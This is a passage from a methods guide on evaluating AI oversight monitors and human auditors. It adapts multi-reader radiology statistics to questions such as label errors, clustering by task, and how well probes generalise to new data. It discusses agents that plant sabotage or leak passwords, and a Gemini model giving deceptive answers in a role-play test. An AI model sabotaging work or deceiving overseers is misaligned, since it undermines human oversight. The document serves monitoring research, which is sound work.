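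Segeroth and colleagues used a crossover design to test colour maps that highlight parts of the heart muscle with poor blood supply. They put one junior resident, one experienced resident and one expert in each of two groups. One group first read cases 1 to 60 with the maps and cases 61 to 119 without, and the other group did the reverse. At least two weeks later, each group reread the cases with the conditions reversed, for a total of 1,428 readings.

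With the maps, the average true positive rate rose from 34% to 46%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 17% to 25%. Segeroth and colleagues tested each doctor separately, which treats the readers as fixed, and found a significant increase in true positives for three of the six. The change in true positive rate ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 32 across the six doctors, and a paired t-test on these changes gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 26 points (p = 0.07). The interval includes zero even without the uncertainty from sampling patients, so the study doesn't quite show that the maps help doctors in general find more heart damage.

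Some of the improvement also came from the doctors' greater willingness to flag cases. The three doctors whose true positive rate rose most also had the three largest increases in false positives. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, and the maps raised it only from 0.58 to 0.60. The doctors also rated their certainty on a five-level scale, which could have supported a fuller comparison.

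Two weeks may be enough to forget a heart scan, but an auditor who finds a password leak hidden in a transcript will probably remember it for longer. The auditor might then catch the leak in the unaided session only because they saw the monitor's warning earlier, which would make the monitor look less useful than it is. Researchers can lengthen the gap between sessions or show each auditor each transcript only once, with the monitor's help for half of the transcripts and without it for the rest. The second option needs an analysis that handles designs other than the five designs above.

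A crossover also works when readers have separate cases. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* tested software for finding prostate cancer and divided 480 cases among 16 readers. Each reader read 30 cases with and without the software, four weeks apart. This required 960 readings, while a factorial design would have required 15,360.

### Where reference labels come from

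Errors in the reference labels make an AUC less accurate. Labels are most certain when researchers plant the bad behaviour themselves. If they told an agent to install a vulnerable package and can see in the logs that it did, the case is bad, whatever any reader thinks. They need to check the logs because the agent may have ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out, in which case a harmless transcript would be labelled bad. An agent can also misbehave without being told to, so researchers should check at least some of their benign cases too.

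However, planted cases may differ from the ones that matter. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is a particular problem for deception. In one test they discuss, a model is told that it is a secret agent guarding documents, and the president asks it about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The test labels the answer dishonest, though it may be closer to fiction than to an attempt to fool anyone.

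When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Asking the question may have made Gemini more likely to give that answer. Still, a monitor that does well on these cases may have learned to recognise role-play. This is less of a problem for sabotage, since a deleted file is gone whatever the agent intended, but planted sabotage could be clumsier than real sabotage.

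Researchers can also label a case deceptive if the agent writes in its reasoning that it plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all unstated deception as benign. The method also biases the comparison between readers. A monitor that searches the reasoning for stated bad intentions will match the labels closely, while a probe that detects unstated deception will appear to raise false alarms.

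For behaviour that nobody planted, researchers usually get reference labels from a panel of people or another model. Studies of medical AI can also depend on human judgement for their labels. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 studies of AI that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, found that 33 took their labels from experts who read the same images as the AI. The review notes that an accuracy figure obtained this way describes "agreement with a reader". Only six studies used an independent test for current infection, either a three-dimensional scan or a tissue sample.

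Existing monitors can also distort the set of labelled cases. If a company investigates only the transcripts that its current monitor flags, it never learns about the bad behaviour the monitor missed. The monitor will then look better in a comparison than it should. The FDA calls this *verification bias*.

### Adjudication that is independent of the readers

The people who decide the labels should not also be readers in the study, and they should work without seeing the readers' scores. They should ideally have better evidence than the readers, too. For example, in *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians*, three neuroradiologists each scored 54 brain scans taken after suspected strokes and settled disagreements by majority. They knew the patients' symptoms and whether treatment had worked, and could look at later scans that showed how the damage had developed. A separate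 group of ten doctors then read the scans for the study.

In oversight, the equivalent of a later scan might be the tool logs, the final state of the files, or the result of running the agent's code. An adjudicator who reads only the transcript may miss the same things the auditors miss. Adjudicators should not see any monitor's output. A model that helps with the labels should not come from the same family as a monitor in the study, though even models from different companies can share errors.

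A small team may not have enough people for a separate panel. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* instead scored each of three readers on the cases where the other two agreed. This avoids marking readers against their own opinions, but it drops every case the other two disagreed on. Those are likely to be the hard ones, so everyone's accuracy will probably look better than it is. Each reader is also scored on a slightly different set of cases, and two readers who agree can both be wrong.

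### What label errors do to a gap

If the label errors have nothing to do with the readers' scores, they pull every AUC towards 0.5. Suppose a share *a* of the cases labelled bad are really benign, and a share *b* of those labelled benign are really bad. For a reader whose true AUC is *A*:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

If 10% of the transcripts under each label are mislabeled, AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84 become 0.74 and 0.77, and the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.032. The better reader still has the higher AUC, but the study would need more transcripts to detect the difference.

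Label errors that shrink the measured gap are more dangerous in a noninferiority study because they make it easier for a monitor to pass. If a monitor's true shortfall is 0.06, the same label errors reduce the measured shortfall to 0.048, which is within a margin of 0.05.

Errors that a reader shares with the labeller can reverse the result. Take 100 transcripts, 55 bad and 45 benign, and a labelling model that misses five of the bad ones. A monitor from the same model family also misses them, and gives them the same scores as benign transcripts. On the other 50 bad transcripts, its AUC is 0.84. The auditors find the five missed cases no harder than the rest and have an AUC of 0.84 on all 55:

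| | Monitor's AUC | Auditors' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With correct labels | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| With the labelling model's labels | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The monitor seems to be better by 0.03 when it is worse by 0.03. More transcripts from the same source would only make the wrong answer look more certain, and an MRMC interval wouldn't reveal the problem because its calculation assumes the labels are correct. Researchers can get some idea of the risk by recomputing the gap with each adjudicator's labels. If the sign changes, they can't tell from the study which is better. A stable sign doesn't rule out the problem, because all the adjudicators could have missed the same cases.

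### Which inequalities matter

A monitor and an auditor never work under identical conditions. What matters is whether a difference between them would also exist in real use. If so, it is part of what the study is comparing. If the study created it, the result may not carry over:

| | Part of the question | A flaw in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A probe reads activations and auditors read text | The monitor's prompt describes the planted behaviour, but the auditors' instructions don't |
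| Time | A monitor finishes in seconds | Auditors get ten minutes for a transcript that would normally take an hour |
| Preparation | A probe needs labelled examples | Researchers adjust a monitor's prompt on the test transcripts |
| Fatigue | Auditors tire during a normal working day | Auditors read a month's transcripts in a weekend |
| Share of bad cases | Auditors know from experience that sabotage is rare | Only the monitor's prompt says that half the transcripts are bad |

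Whether a difference in conditions makes a comparison unfair depends on the claim. A company choosing between a probe and auditors needn't care that only the probe has access to activations, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model understands transcripts better than people do should give both the same text. Petrick and colleagues note that radiology studies often show doctors only the images, without the patient history they would normally have. That can be acceptable for measuring how much an AI tool helps, but it doesn't fairly measure how well doctors do in practice. The same applies to studies where auditors can't search the code or rerun a command.

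The instructions readers get matter as much as the evidence they see. Segeroth and colleagues compared their readings with the original hospital reports on the same 119 patients. The hospital doctors were looking mainly for blood clots in the lungs and tears in the aorta, and their reports identified 10% of the heart attacks and other cases of poor blood supply to the heart. The study's readers, who had to answer a specific question about the heart muscle, found 34% without the maps. They also raised false alarms for 17% of the patients without these conditions, while the original reports had none. These were different doctors, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, we may learn little from a study that asks auditors to look for sabotage about code reviewers who come across it during routine work.

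Readers need practice before the study starts, or their results on the first cases will partly reflect how quickly they learn. The FDA recommends practising with the rating scale on both normal and abnormal cases that are not in the test. The equivalent for a monitor is tuning its prompt or threshold on separate transcripts. If researchers try twenty prompts on the test set and report the best, the monitor gets twenty attempts while each auditor gets one. Reusing a test set causes the same problem more slowly, as developers learn which changes raise the score. The FDA suggests drawing test cases at random from a larger and growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, and logging every access.

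Each reader should get the transcripts in a different random order, so that fatigue and learning don't always affect the same cases. Order doesn't matter for a language model that reads each transcript in a fresh conversation, but it might if researchers put several transcripts in one prompt. Time is harder to equalise. The colour maps made two of the six doctors significantly slower and two significantly faster, so a fixed limit would have affected them differently. Unless the real job has a time limit, it is probably better for researchers to let auditors take as long as they need and report how long they took.

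### Hiding the share of bad cases

Oversight studies often use samples in which about half the transcripts are bad, because a realistic sample might contain hardly any bad ones. Raising the proportion of bad transcripts doesn't directly change the AUC, which compares bad cases with benign ones whatever their numbers. But the FDA warns that readers who realise how common the abnormal cases are may behave differently, and that this can bias the AUC as well as the true and false positive rates.

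According to Mallett and colleagues, a basic feature of a good study is that readers don't know what share of the cases is abnormal. This only partly works with auditors, because after finding sabotage in six of the first ten transcripts, they will expect more. A language model that reads each transcript separately can't learn this way, so the auditors may gain a useful hint that the monitor lacks, or a suspicion that worsens their judgement of benign cases. Using fewer bad transcripts reduces the effect but requires a larger study. Researchers can also ask auditors afterwards what share they thought was bad, and check whether their scores drifted upwards during the study.

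### Reporting the human side

Published studies often leave out these details. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 radiology studies and found that 11 didn't describe the readers' experience and only 31 described training them for the task. In 34 studies, the researchers selected cases by something beyond the disease, such as difficulty, but only 18 of those studies explained how.

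*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a list for human comparisons that would suit oversight research too. Under it, researchers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and explain their choice if they summarise human performance with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model. If they make no human comparison, they should explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgement.

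An oversight study should describe its monitors in the same detail, including the model version, the full prompt, which transcripts the researchers used to tune it, and how many versions they tried. It should also publish a table of who read which transcript, in what order and under which condition. Without that table, a later analyst can't work out which errors the readers share.

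## Cases grouped by task, and performance on unseen tasks

Oversight researchers usually build a few environments or assignments, called *tasks*, and run an agent on each one many times. METR's monitoring study, for example, had nine side tasks. Transcripts from one task share files, instructions and often the same planted misbehaviour, so a monitor that recognises the misbehaviour once will probably recognise it again. Ratings in an MRMC study are already grouped by reader and by case (*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*). Tasks add another grouping, which the standard MRMC methods leave out because they treat cases as independent.

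### How much ten transcripts from one task are worth

Statisticians call such groups *clusters* and measure how alike their members are with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). *Intraclass correlation coefficients for cluster randomized trials in care pathways*, a study of heart failure treatment, gives the usual definition, which for tasks becomes:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

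An ICC of 0 means a reader's results on two transcripts from the same task are no more alike than on two from different tasks. An ICC of 1 means a reader gets either all of a task's transcripts right or all of them wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of bad transcripts, and its hits and misses have an ICC of 0.3. If it catches one bad transcript from a task, it has a 79% chance of catching another from that task. If it misses one, its chance of catching another is 49%.

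Clustering multiplies the variance of an average, such as a true positive rate, by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases per task. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the design effect as the factor by which a clustered sample has to be larger than a simple random one. With 20 tasks, ten bad transcripts per task and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 transcripts therefore give as much information as about 54 independent ones (200/3.7), which raises the standard error of a 70% true positive rate from 0.032 to 0.062.

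| Tasks | Bad transcripts per task | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

Running the agent ten times as often on the same 20 tasks adds the equivalent of only 11 independent transcripts. However often the agent runs, 20 tasks can't provide more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent transcripts.

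In the diabetes study, laboratory data were cheap to collect once a medical practice had enrolled, so the researchers collected them from about 121 patients per practice, but interviews were expensive, so they interviewed a random sample of about 15 per practice. Auditors' time is also expensive, so it makes sense to give them a few transcripts from each of many tasks, even if the agent could easily produce hundreds per task.

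### Standard errors that allow for tasks

Real evaluations can have ICCs close to the 0.3 assumed earlier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to tests of language models. MGSM, one of these tests, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has about three per passage.

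The calculation doesn't need an ICC. Take four tasks with five bad transcripts each:

| Task | First monitor's catches | Catches minus 3.5 | Second monitor's catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |

The first monitor catches 14 of 20, or 70%, an average of 3.5 per task. To get the clustered standard error, the analyst squares each task's deviation from 3.5, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of transcripts. The result is √17/20, or 0.21, about twice the 0.10 from the formula for independent transcripts. Four tasks are too few for a reliable standard error, but the steps are the same with forty.

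To compare two monitors, Miller applies the same calculation to the differences between their results. The first monitor catches one more transcript than the second in each of tasks A, B and C, and neither catches any in D. The gap is 3 out of 20, or 0.15, and its clustered standard error is only 0.04, because the difficulty of task D affects both monitors equally. A study can therefore measure the gap between two monitors fairly precisely even if its estimate of each monitor's true positive rate is imprecise.

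The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements these methods, calculating paired and clustered standard errors from a table of test items. Its paper attributes the threefold increase in Miller to repeated answers to the same question, but the figure came from different questions about the same passage, which also form clusters. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) cover clustered data for accuracy and the F1 score, another summary of yes-or-no verdicts. They argue that omitting uncertainty was tolerable in informal comparisons but matters more when results decide whether a model meets a required standard.

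Some published studies don't identify which task each transcript came from. A later analyst can still calculate how strong the clustering would have to be for the result to lose significance. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* had no patient identifiers, so it tested ICCs from 0 to 0.5 and recorded the lowest at which each of 66 results would lose significance. Suppose an oversight paper used ten transcripts per task and reports a gap of three standard errors, calculated without accounting for tasks. The gap loses significance once the design effect exceeds (3/1.96)², or 2.3, which requires an ICC of only about 0.15.

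### Why AUC behaves differently

The design effect formula works for a true positive rate because every case in the average is bad, but an AUC compares bad cases with benign ones. Suppose one task involves deleting files, which makes all its transcripts look somewhat suspicious. Higher scores on its bad transcripts raise the AUC, while higher scores on its benign ones lower it. If the task supplies equal numbers of both, the two effects largely cancel.

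The size of the difference is easy to calculate for bell-shaped scores. Take 100 bad and 100 benign transcripts, an AUC of 0.80, and an ICC of 0.3 for the scores of transcripts with the same label:

| Where the 200 transcripts come from | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|
| 200 separate tasks | 0.031 |
| 20 tasks, each with five bad and five benign | 0.029 |
| 10 tasks with only bad transcripts and 10 with only benign | 0.056 |

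In this example, clustering nearly doubles the standard error when each task has only sabotage transcripts or only benign ones, but it doesn't reduce precision when every task has both. Researchers who plant sabotage in some tasks and take benign transcripts from others therefore lose a lot of precision. They could avoid this by also running each sabotage task without the sabotage.

The example assumes that the reader separates bad transcripts from benign ones equally well in every task. If the AUC within a task varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10, then with 20 tasks the standard error is at least 0.10/√20, or about 0.022, no matter how many transcripts each task has.

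Radiologists face the same problem when one patient has both diseased and healthy arteries. *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* implements Obuchowski's 1997 method and applies it to an example with 65 arteries from 36 patients. One term in the variance formula measures how much the results for diseased and healthy arteries in the same patient vary together. This term raised the variance of the AUC by about 9% for one reader and lowered it by about 1% for the other.

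As with the conversations discussed earlier, an AUC averaged within tasks can differ from one pooled across them. Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, call the average within clusters (here, tasks) the *personalized AUC*. Their *population AUC* compares a bad case from one cluster with a benign case from another. Suppose bad transcripts score 1.5 points higher on average than benign ones from the same task, and scores within a task have a standard deviation of 1. The within-task AUC is 0.86. If whole tasks also shift up or down with a standard deviation of 1, the population AUC is 0.77. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.68.

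The population AUC can be higher instead if bad cases are concentrated in clusters with high scores. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) report an example in *Confidence Without Cause*. They trained a probe to predict whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, would lower a language model's confidence in the right answer. They grouped the prompts into families, each with four versions of one problem that differ only in the irrelevant detail. A family is "sensitive" if changing the detail lowers the model's confidence by more than a preset amount.

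On 15 families written after training, the probe's AUC was 0.820. Five of the families contained a distracting quantity in the same units as the answer, and two of those were sensitive. The other ten restated a quantity in different units, and eight of those were sensitive. The AUC was only 0.667 within the first type and 0.6875 within the second. The overall AUC was higher because the probe was better at ranking families of different types. Among pairs of one sensitive and one non-sensitive family, it correctly ranked 26 of the 28 pairs across types (93%) and 15 of the 22 pairs within a type (68%). A score based only on the type of family would have had an AUC of 0.70.

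A monitor could do the same in an oversight study by learning which tasks tend to contain sabotage instead of what sabotage looks like. It should use this knowledge if agents really do misbehave more often on some kinds of work. Michael and Tian give the similar example of viral load, which differs between patients because some of them are ill. But if researchers simply put more sabotage in some tasks than in others, the monitor gets credit for detecting a pattern that exists only in the study. Researchers can prevent this by using the same share of bad transcripts in every task.

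### Resampling or averaging by task

The simplest way to account for tasks when comparing AUCs is to resample tasks instead of transcripts in the bootstrap. With 20 tasks, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement and keeps every transcript from each drawn task, along with every reader's scores. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average but allows it for more complicated measures, and an AUC is one of these. Each resample must use the same tasks for every reader, so that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Mishra and colleagues resampled whole families in this way 10,000 times. On the main set of 135 families, their probe had an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a much simpler predictor based on how uncertain the model was about its next word. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135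 families were too few to show whether reading the model's activations helped.

To treat auditors as a random factor too, researchers can draw both auditors and tasks in each round, but this counts some of the noise more than once and makes the interval somewhat wide. Alternatively, they can keep the Obuchowski-Rockette test and change only its jackknife, leaving out one whole task at a time instead of one case and using the number of tasks for K in the covariance formula.

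Neither method works well with very few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against the usual normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of their examples has 20 questions. In a clustered study, the relevant count is the number of tasks. For a simple average, the usual bootstrap interval is about 9% too narrow with 20 tasks and about 20% too narrow with nine.

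Averaging within tasks first is more transparent. The analyst computes each auditor's AUC in each task under both conditions, takes the difference, and ends up with a table of gaps that has a row for each auditor and a column for each task. If the auditors are fixed, a t-test on the column averages is enough. If both auditors and tasks are random, the variance of the overall gap is:

variance of the gap = (variance of auditors' average gaps)/J + (variance of tasks' average gaps)/T − (residual variance)/(J × T)

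J is the number of auditors and T is the number of tasks. The residual variance is the variance left in the table after removing each auditor's and each task's average. The formula subtracts it once because both of the other terms include it.

Suppose the five auditors from the earlier example, who gained 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 and 0 from a monitor's help, read 20 tasks. The tasks' average gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the residual standard deviation is 0.15. The variance of the overall average gap is then 0.00031 + 0.00050 − 0.00023, so the average of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.024. A standard error calculated from the auditors' averages alone would be 0.018.

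This method needs both bad and benign transcripts in every task, and it estimates the within-task AUC, which may not be what matters to a team using a single threshold. It also gives a task with ten transcripts the same weight as one with a hundred. Miao's *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* describes a method that also weights clusters equally but doesn't need both kinds of case in each cluster. The analyst picks one case at random from each cluster, runs an ordinary ROC analysis on those cases, and repeats with new picks.

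### Modelling each rating

A mixed model can estimate how much of the variation comes from readers, tasks and cases. It can't use AUC directly, but it can use each verdict or rating. For yes-or-no verdicts on bad transcripts, one such model is:

log-odds of a flag = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + Tₜ + C꜀ + (RT)ⱼₜ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + (τT)ᵢₜ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. The terms μ, τᵢ, Rⱼ and (τR)ᵢⱼ have the same roles as in the Obuchowski-Rockette model. The others are new:

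- Tₜ is how easy task t is for readers in general.
- C꜀ is how easy transcript c is compared with others from its task.
- (RT)ⱼₜ is a reader's particular strength or weakness on one task. A database engineer may be unusually good at spotting sabotage of a database.
- (τT)ᵢₜ is how much the condition's effect differs on task t. A monitor may help a lot with leaked passwords and not at all with subtle bugs.

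The variance of (τT)ᵢₜ matters most for predicting how much a monitor will help on new tasks, and estimating it well requires more tasks. After fitting the model, the analyst should check that data simulated from it look like the real data, for instance in how much detection rates vary between tasks. The analyst can then simulate new readers and tasks under both conditions and convert the results back into true positive rates. *Generalized linear mixed models for multi-reader multi-case studies of diagnostic tests* proposes models of this type for radiology.

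The ICC from such a model shouldn't go into the design effect formula, because it describes the unobserved log-odds scale and the formula needs the ICC of the yes-or-no results. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* explicitly distinguishes the two and reports the second.

The US standards institute, NIST, has begun to promote mixed models for AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, used them to evaluate 22 language models on three question sets. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

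The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required extra assumptions. They also showed variation that an average hides. The language models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent than their answers to any one fallacy question, and their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Because of the design effect, researchers learn less from repeating a table question than from repeating a fallacy question. NIST calls mixed models "one promising approach" and does not require them.

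### The "Skewed Score" framework

The UK AI Security Institute has developed a similar approach for comparing graders. On its page about the statistics of evaluations, the institute notes that results usually come in layers, with repeated runs of a question grouped within subdomains and domains, and that analysts often ignore this. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies models with such layers to the ratings that people and language models give to other models' answers.

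The framework assumes that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale. Cutpoints divide the scale into the scores from 1 to 10, and the analysis estimates where they lie, so the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. The position is a sum:

position = overall level + grader + model that wrote the answer + item + grader-by-item

The grader-by-item term shows whether some graders are unusually harsh on particular items, meaning individual questions. When there are several human and several automated graders, each grader's effect comes from a distribution for its type, and each type has its own average and spread. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough range of plausible values for each quantity, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it.

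This framework can estimate things that an MRMC analysis of AUC does not measure, such as how lenient a monitor is compared with the auditors. That difference matters to a team that applies one threshold to both. The framework can also test whether a grader favours longer answers or answers from its own model family, and it can separate bias from noise. In one simulated example, graders' agreement was worse than chance, but most of the disagreement disappeared after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general leniency. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in practice.

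MRMC analysis measures accuracy against the reference labels, whereas Dubois and colleagues treat human scores as a form of ground truth when they compare the two types of grader. MRMC analysis also doesn't need to assume a shape for the distribution of ratings if it uses the empirical AUC, and researchers have studied its tests in simulations for decades.

Researchers can add the reference label to the statistical model of readers' scores. The label's effect then measures how much higher readers score bad transcripts than benign ones. Letting this effect vary by reader and by task shows which readers separate bad transcripts from benign ones well, and on which tasks. Researchers can then simulate scores from the fitted model to calculate an AUC for each reader, with an uncertainty interval.

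The item effects in *Skewed Score* apply only to the questions in the study, and the model doesn't estimate how much questions vary in a wider population. To support claims about new tasks, the model would need to estimate the spread of task effects, as the framework does for graders. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing the simpler of two models that fit equally well, unless there is a theoretical reason not to. A plan to generalise to new auditors or tasks is such a reason, because dropping their variance would make the interval too narrow for that claim. With only three graders of each type, as in their example, the prior will strongly influence the estimated spread.

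### Same tasks, similar tasks and different tasks

How researchers should treat tasks depends on where they expect the result to hold. The monitor that caught 70% of 200 bad transcripts from 20 tasks could support three quite different claims:

| Claim | Example | Standard error of the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| The rate will hold on new cases from the same tasks | The company reruns its agent on the same 20 coding assignments | 0.027 |
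| The rate will hold on new tasks of the same kind | The same team writes more coding assignments | 0.062 |
| The rate will hold on tasks of another kind | The company uses the monitor on customer-service agents | Unknown |

The smallest standard error leaves out the differences between tasks because it assumes that a repeat of the study would use the same 20. The larger one includes those differences, but it is right only if the 20 tasks represent the population in the claim, and labeling tasks "random" in the software doesn't ensure that. If one team wrote all 20 from a single template, the differences among them will understate how much tasks from other teams would vary.

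A random-effects analysis can't by itself supply a standard error for a different kind of task. It estimates how much coding assignments differ from each other, but not how much customer service differs from coding. The only direct evidence comes from testing the monitor on the other kind of task.

These distinctions matter more when a monitor is trained. If researchers train a probe on some transcripts from a task and test it on others from the same task, they learn only how well it handles new cases from a familiar task. The comparison is also unfair to auditors, who usually see every task for the first time. Researchers should put each task entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and do the same when they adjust a monitor's prompt.

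### What happens to probes on new data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes on data very different from their training data. The probes are meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained them on synthetic conversations from GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including clinical notes, mental health posts and real conversations with chatbots. The test sets had 86 to 2,984 examples, half of them high-stakes. The best type of probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development examples, which were available for four of the datasets.

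This is good evidence that the probes learned more than the style of the synthetic data, but weaker evidence of how well they would do on a new dataset. Only six datasets were tested, and the published error bars don't account for the choice of datasets. GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, and the researchers removed those it rated ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Hand checks mostly agreed with its labels, but real conversations will include ambiguous cases.

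Adding as few as 32 examples from the target datasets to the training data improved the probes considerably, and with enough examples the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor. This is practical advice for anyone deploying a probe, but the improved result applies to new cases from a source the probe has already seen, not to unseen sources.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured the drop directly. They trained five types of probe on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for each of three behaviours, and tested them both on held-out examples of the training kind and on other datasets. The best AUC among the five probes was:

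| Behaviour | Held-out examples of the training kind | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 on AI Liar, 0.706 on Roleplaying |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The two deception tests show how much the choice of new data matters. The probes were trained on identical half-finished facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. AI Liar has the same structure, since only the preceding scenario makes an answer deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ. Researchers who tested only on AI Liar would have concluded that the probes generalise almost perfectly. The sycophancy test also kept the training format, in which a professor states a belief and the assistant replies, but replaced the facts with arithmetic.

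For high-stakes conversations, each of the five probes lost between 0.20 and 0.28. Bajwa and Poesio's attention-based probe had an AUC of only 0.755 on a dataset where the earlier study's probe, on a 70-billion-parameter model, reached about 0.96. They suggest that their model's small size may explain the difference. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because in the earlier study's own comparison of model sizes, which they also cite, the same type of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on the 70-billion one. The two studies also differed in the amount of training data, the parts of the text the probes used and how the researchers chose a layer.

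The probes' ranking also changed on the new data. On familiar high-stakes examples, the attention-based probe scored 0.996 and a probe that averages over the text scored 0.993, but on the new data they scored 0.755 and 0.774 respectively. For deception, three probes tied at 1.000 on familiar examples, so that test gave no way to tell which would do better elsewhere. The monitor that does best on familiar tasks may therefore be the wrong one for new tasks, even when the interval for the comparison is very narrow.

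In their physics study, Mishra and colleagues trained the probe on 134 families of prompts, scored the remaining one, and repeated this for all 135. The AUC was 0.760, with a 95% interval from 0.675 to 0.838. Because whole families were held out, versions of the same problem never appeared in both training and test data, which rules out the most obvious leak.

A held-out family can still closely resemble families in the training data. In 71% of cases, the held-out family shared a template cluster with training families, so the test mostly measures performance on new problems of a familiar kind. Consistent with this, the probe often mistakenly gave high scores to stable families that resembled sensitive ones but lacked the near-matching number that usually causes the problem.

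When Mishra and colleagues held out one whole area of physics at a time, the AUC was 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 when they shuffled the labels (p = 0.368). Shuffled labels should normally give about 0.5, so something in the test's set-up, which the paper doesn't explain, seems to produce high scores without any real signal. With only three areas of physics, even a sound test would have been weak evidence about performance on a fourth.

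The clearest result comes from changing the type of irrelevant detail. A probe trained on problems with an unrelated quantity, such as a wall temperature, had an AUC of 0.451 on problems with a distractor in the same units as the answer. Training on the second type and testing on the first gave an AUC of 0.511. Both are close to chance, even though the model, the subject and the definition of a sensitive family were the same.

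## AUC and detection at a low false alarm rate

Most of the comparisons so far use AUC, which is also the average true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 1. A team that monitors AI agents works at a single threshold, and its reviewers have time for only so many false alarms. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the benign ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. The general formula is:

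share of alarms that are real = (π × TPR) / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Here π is the share of transcripts that are bad, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If reviewing an alarm takes half an hour, the false positive rate largely decides what monitoring costs:

| False positive rate | Alarms per 100,000 transcripts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,075 | 1.6% | 2,538 |
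| 1% | 1,079 | 7.4% | 540 |
| 0.1% | 180 | 44% | 90 |

The table keeps the true positive rate at 80% for simplicity, although raising a threshold usually lowers it.

Cancer screening has the same problem. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) covers 249,402 mammograms from southern Denmark, of which 0.8% came from women with breast cancer. The first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged 63.5% of the cancers and only 2.3% of the healthy cases, but 81% of those flags were false alarms.

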